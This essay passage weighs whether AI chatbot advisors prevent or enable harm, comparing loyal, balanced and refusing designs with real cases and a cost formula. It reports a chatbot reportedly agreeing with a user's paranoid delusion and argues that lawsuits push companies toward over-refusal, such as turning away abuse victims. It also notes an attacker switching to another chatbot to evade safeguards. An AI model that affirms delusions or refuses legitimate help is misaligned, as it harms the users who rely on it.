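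In January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. ChatGPT may have added very little to the plan. OpenAI said it had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT had reportedly agreed with his delusion that people were plotting against him. Those conversations may have contributed to his grievance.

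The fourth premise is that people would ask for advice in time and follow it. These cases show that people can ask in time and still not follow the advice. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had more than two years of conversations with a chatbot and didn't follow the good advice she got. But such cases can't show how often advice works. When a chatbot talks someone out of an attack, there are no victims and usually no news story, so the public record could be the same whether a chatbot had prevented a hundred attacks or none.

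The effect of AI advisors also depends on who would have advised these people otherwise. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington State with conspiracy in the Tumbler Ridge attack. They allege that she chatted with the attacker for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police. If they are right, at least one human confidant was far worse than a chatbot that sometimes objected.

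### Why averages mislead

Suppose a million people ask an AI about a quarrel, a debt or a tax return, and its advice prevents an average of 50 dollars of harm per person, or 50 million dollars in all. The AI also helps one other person with a cyberattack, and that help adds 100 million dollars of damage. The AI has increased net harm by 50 million dollars, even though the typical user behaves slightly better because of it.

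A random sample of 1,000 of these users would have about a 0.1% chance of including the attacker. The experiments on AI advice had at most a few thousand participants, so they could not have detected this kind of uplift. Sharma and colleagues had a large enough sample, but they removed conversations that showed malicious intent.

For the same reason, c should be the share of harm done by people who use AI, rather than theaction of offenders who use it. If 1% of fraudsters do half of the damage, and all of that 1% use AI, then c is at least 50% even if no other fraudster uses it.

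Very capable attackers seem to account for much of the most serious hacking. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believes about 75% had links to foreign states. But states employ their own experts and can run their own models, so a public chatbot may help them less than it helps a moderately skilled criminal, who knows what to ask for but couldn't carry out the attack alone.

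An advisor's refusal also reduces harm only if the person can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's safeguards. The NCSC blamed the falling cost of attacks largely on hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

Ordinary users can switch too. OpenAI said in a court filing that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had turned to Grok, a competing chatbot, to avoid ChatGPT's safety features (Mekelburg, 2026, *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots*). She once complained to ChatGPT that Grok would have done what ChatGPT had just refused to do. OpenAI has an interest in pointing to a competitor, but the quoted message fits its account.

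Safeguards can be worthwhile even when people can get around them. West German motorcycle thieves could have brought a helmet, but most apparently didn't. A refusal probably deters people with a passing idea more than people with a settled plan, and it does more good if the alternative is clearly less capable.

### Advice to potential victims

The formula so far covers only people who might do harm, but their potential victims can also ask for advice. One can include them by adding a term H × v for each kind of harm, where *v* is the share of that harm they avoid because of an AI's advice. If this share is 2% for online fraud in the imaginary country, potential victims avoid 800 million dollars of harm. That is more than the 600 million dollar increase in fraud in the table, which already accounts for the fraudsters whom advice stops.

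Helping people recognize scams may be the most promising part of the case for AI advisors. Someone who gets a strange message that appears to come from their bank wants to know the truth and has no reason to ignore a good answer. Unlike someone in a fistfight, they can also often wait a few minutes before sending money.

Companies can benefit in the same way, especially if ordinary precautions would stop most attacks. AI already helps software makers find and fix weaknesses faster. The programmers who maintain Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough.

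Bad advice can also put victims in danger. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* summarizes two studies by Vijay Prakash and colleagues. In the first, experts examined chatbots' responses to 900 questions about computer security and found outdated guidance, wrong instructions and too many recommendations to buy security products. The second covered abuse through technology, such as a partner spying on someone's phone, and drew on the views of people who had experienced it.

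In such cases, technically correct advice can be unsafe. A woman who removes spyware from her phone may alert the man who installed it, destroy the evidence and provoke him to retaliate before she has somewhere to go. A good advisor would first ask who else can see the phone. Prakash and colleagues judged the quality of answers but did not track what happened to people who followed them, so nobody knows how large v is or whether it is positive for every group.

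### Loyal, balanced and refusing advisors

A company can influence most of these inputs by how it designs the advisor. The simplest design is an advisor that helps its user get what they want and gives no weight to anyone else.

The best argument for an AI advisor loyal to its user is that people would tell it the truth, as they tell a lawyer. Much harm is also bad for the person who does it, so an advisor that knew their plans could warn them. A loyal advisor would have urged Sam Waksal not to tell his daughter to sell her shares. One that called the plan sensible would have been sycophantic, not loyal. Victims also need an advisor who is on their side. A woman planning to leave a violent partner shouldn't have to persuade an AI that her safety matters more than his wish to know where she is.

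But when people benefit from harming others, an advisor loyal to them makes things worse. It would tell the landlord which students are least likely to sue for their deposits.

Another design also weighs harm to people outside the conversation. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the constitution it published in January 2026, which ranks ethics above helpfulness. Such an advisor would tell the shop owner about the instalment plan and explain the law honestly to the landlord, but it wouldn't help either of them cheat more safely. At its best, it keeps most of the benefits of loyal advice and removes most of the help with causing harm. It can also appeal to the user's conscience.

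The drawback is that the advisor has to judge other people's interests after hearing only one side. It may mistake an abuser for a victim, or treat a victim's questions as suspicious. And if a few companies advise more than a billion people, their staff decide how much weight to give the interests of a great many strangers.

People may also stop consulting a balanced advisor. In the imaginary country, suppose the 5% uplift for tax evaders came from a loyal advisor. If a balanced one prevents as much evasion but reduces the uplift to 1%, it prevents a net 1.35 billion dollars of harm instead of 0.75 billion. It could lose almost half of the evaders who would have consulted it and still do better, as long as those who left got no help elsewhere. But if they switch to an AI that gives them no useful warnings and raises their evasion by 10%, the balanced advisor loses its advantage once about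 a fifth of them have left. The first to leave may well be those with the most to hide, for whom good advice would have been most valuable.

How many people leave an advisor that disagrees with them probably depends on how it disagrees. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favored, for reasons the person would share. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the other option.

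People chose to ask the third advisor 40% of the time, eight to ten percentage points more than either of the others. They seem to have valued hearing a different conclusion when the argument for it started from something they cared about. An advisor that disagrees with the shop owner might therefore do better to talk about the shop's reputation in the neighborhood than about the duty to pay tax.

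This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since each of the three advisors would get a third of the choices by chance. The preference also weakened when people imagined using the advisors for new tasks. Nobody in the study was angry or planning to cheat, and both options in each dilemma were respectable. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, people preferred replies that took their side.

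An advisor can also refuse to discuss anything that might help someone do harm. This makes most sense when the possible damage is enormous and good advice is unlikely to prevent it, because refusing then loses little. It is also easier to check than a design that relies on judgment. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same user had asked it to edit reports on a wider set of covert operations, so the effort as a whole didn't depend on ChatGPT's plan.

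Lawsuits push AI companies to make their chatbots refuse more requests. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Victims can sue over a chatbot's harmful help, but hardly anyone can sue because it withheld good advice. A company that wants to avoid blame may therefore refuse more often than is best for everyone. For example, it would turn away a woman who asks how partners track phones, along with men who want to track a partner's phone.

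A company can use different designs for different requests. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should decline some requests even if only one person in a million would use the answer to do harm, and help with others even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the harm they could do is small. This is a sensible response to the problem with averages. An advisor needs little more than loyalty to the user when asked how to split a restaurant bill, but it should give some thought to other taxpayers when asked about hidden income, and it should refuse to help with a cyberattack on a hospital.

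The effect on violence is harder to judge, because an advisor that refuses to help can still keep talking. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT both to refuse instructions that could enable violence and to calm people down. ChatGPT can now also end the conversation, which stops it from helping any further but also from dissuading the person. Another hour of talk could prevent an assault by someone who is furious at their brother but would feel differently by morning. If someone has already ignored 2,000 attempts to dissuade them, one more is unlikely to work, and the best remaining option is probably to tell a person who can intervene. That requires enough people to read the warnings, and the small team that did this work at OpenAI could not keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To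 Help*.
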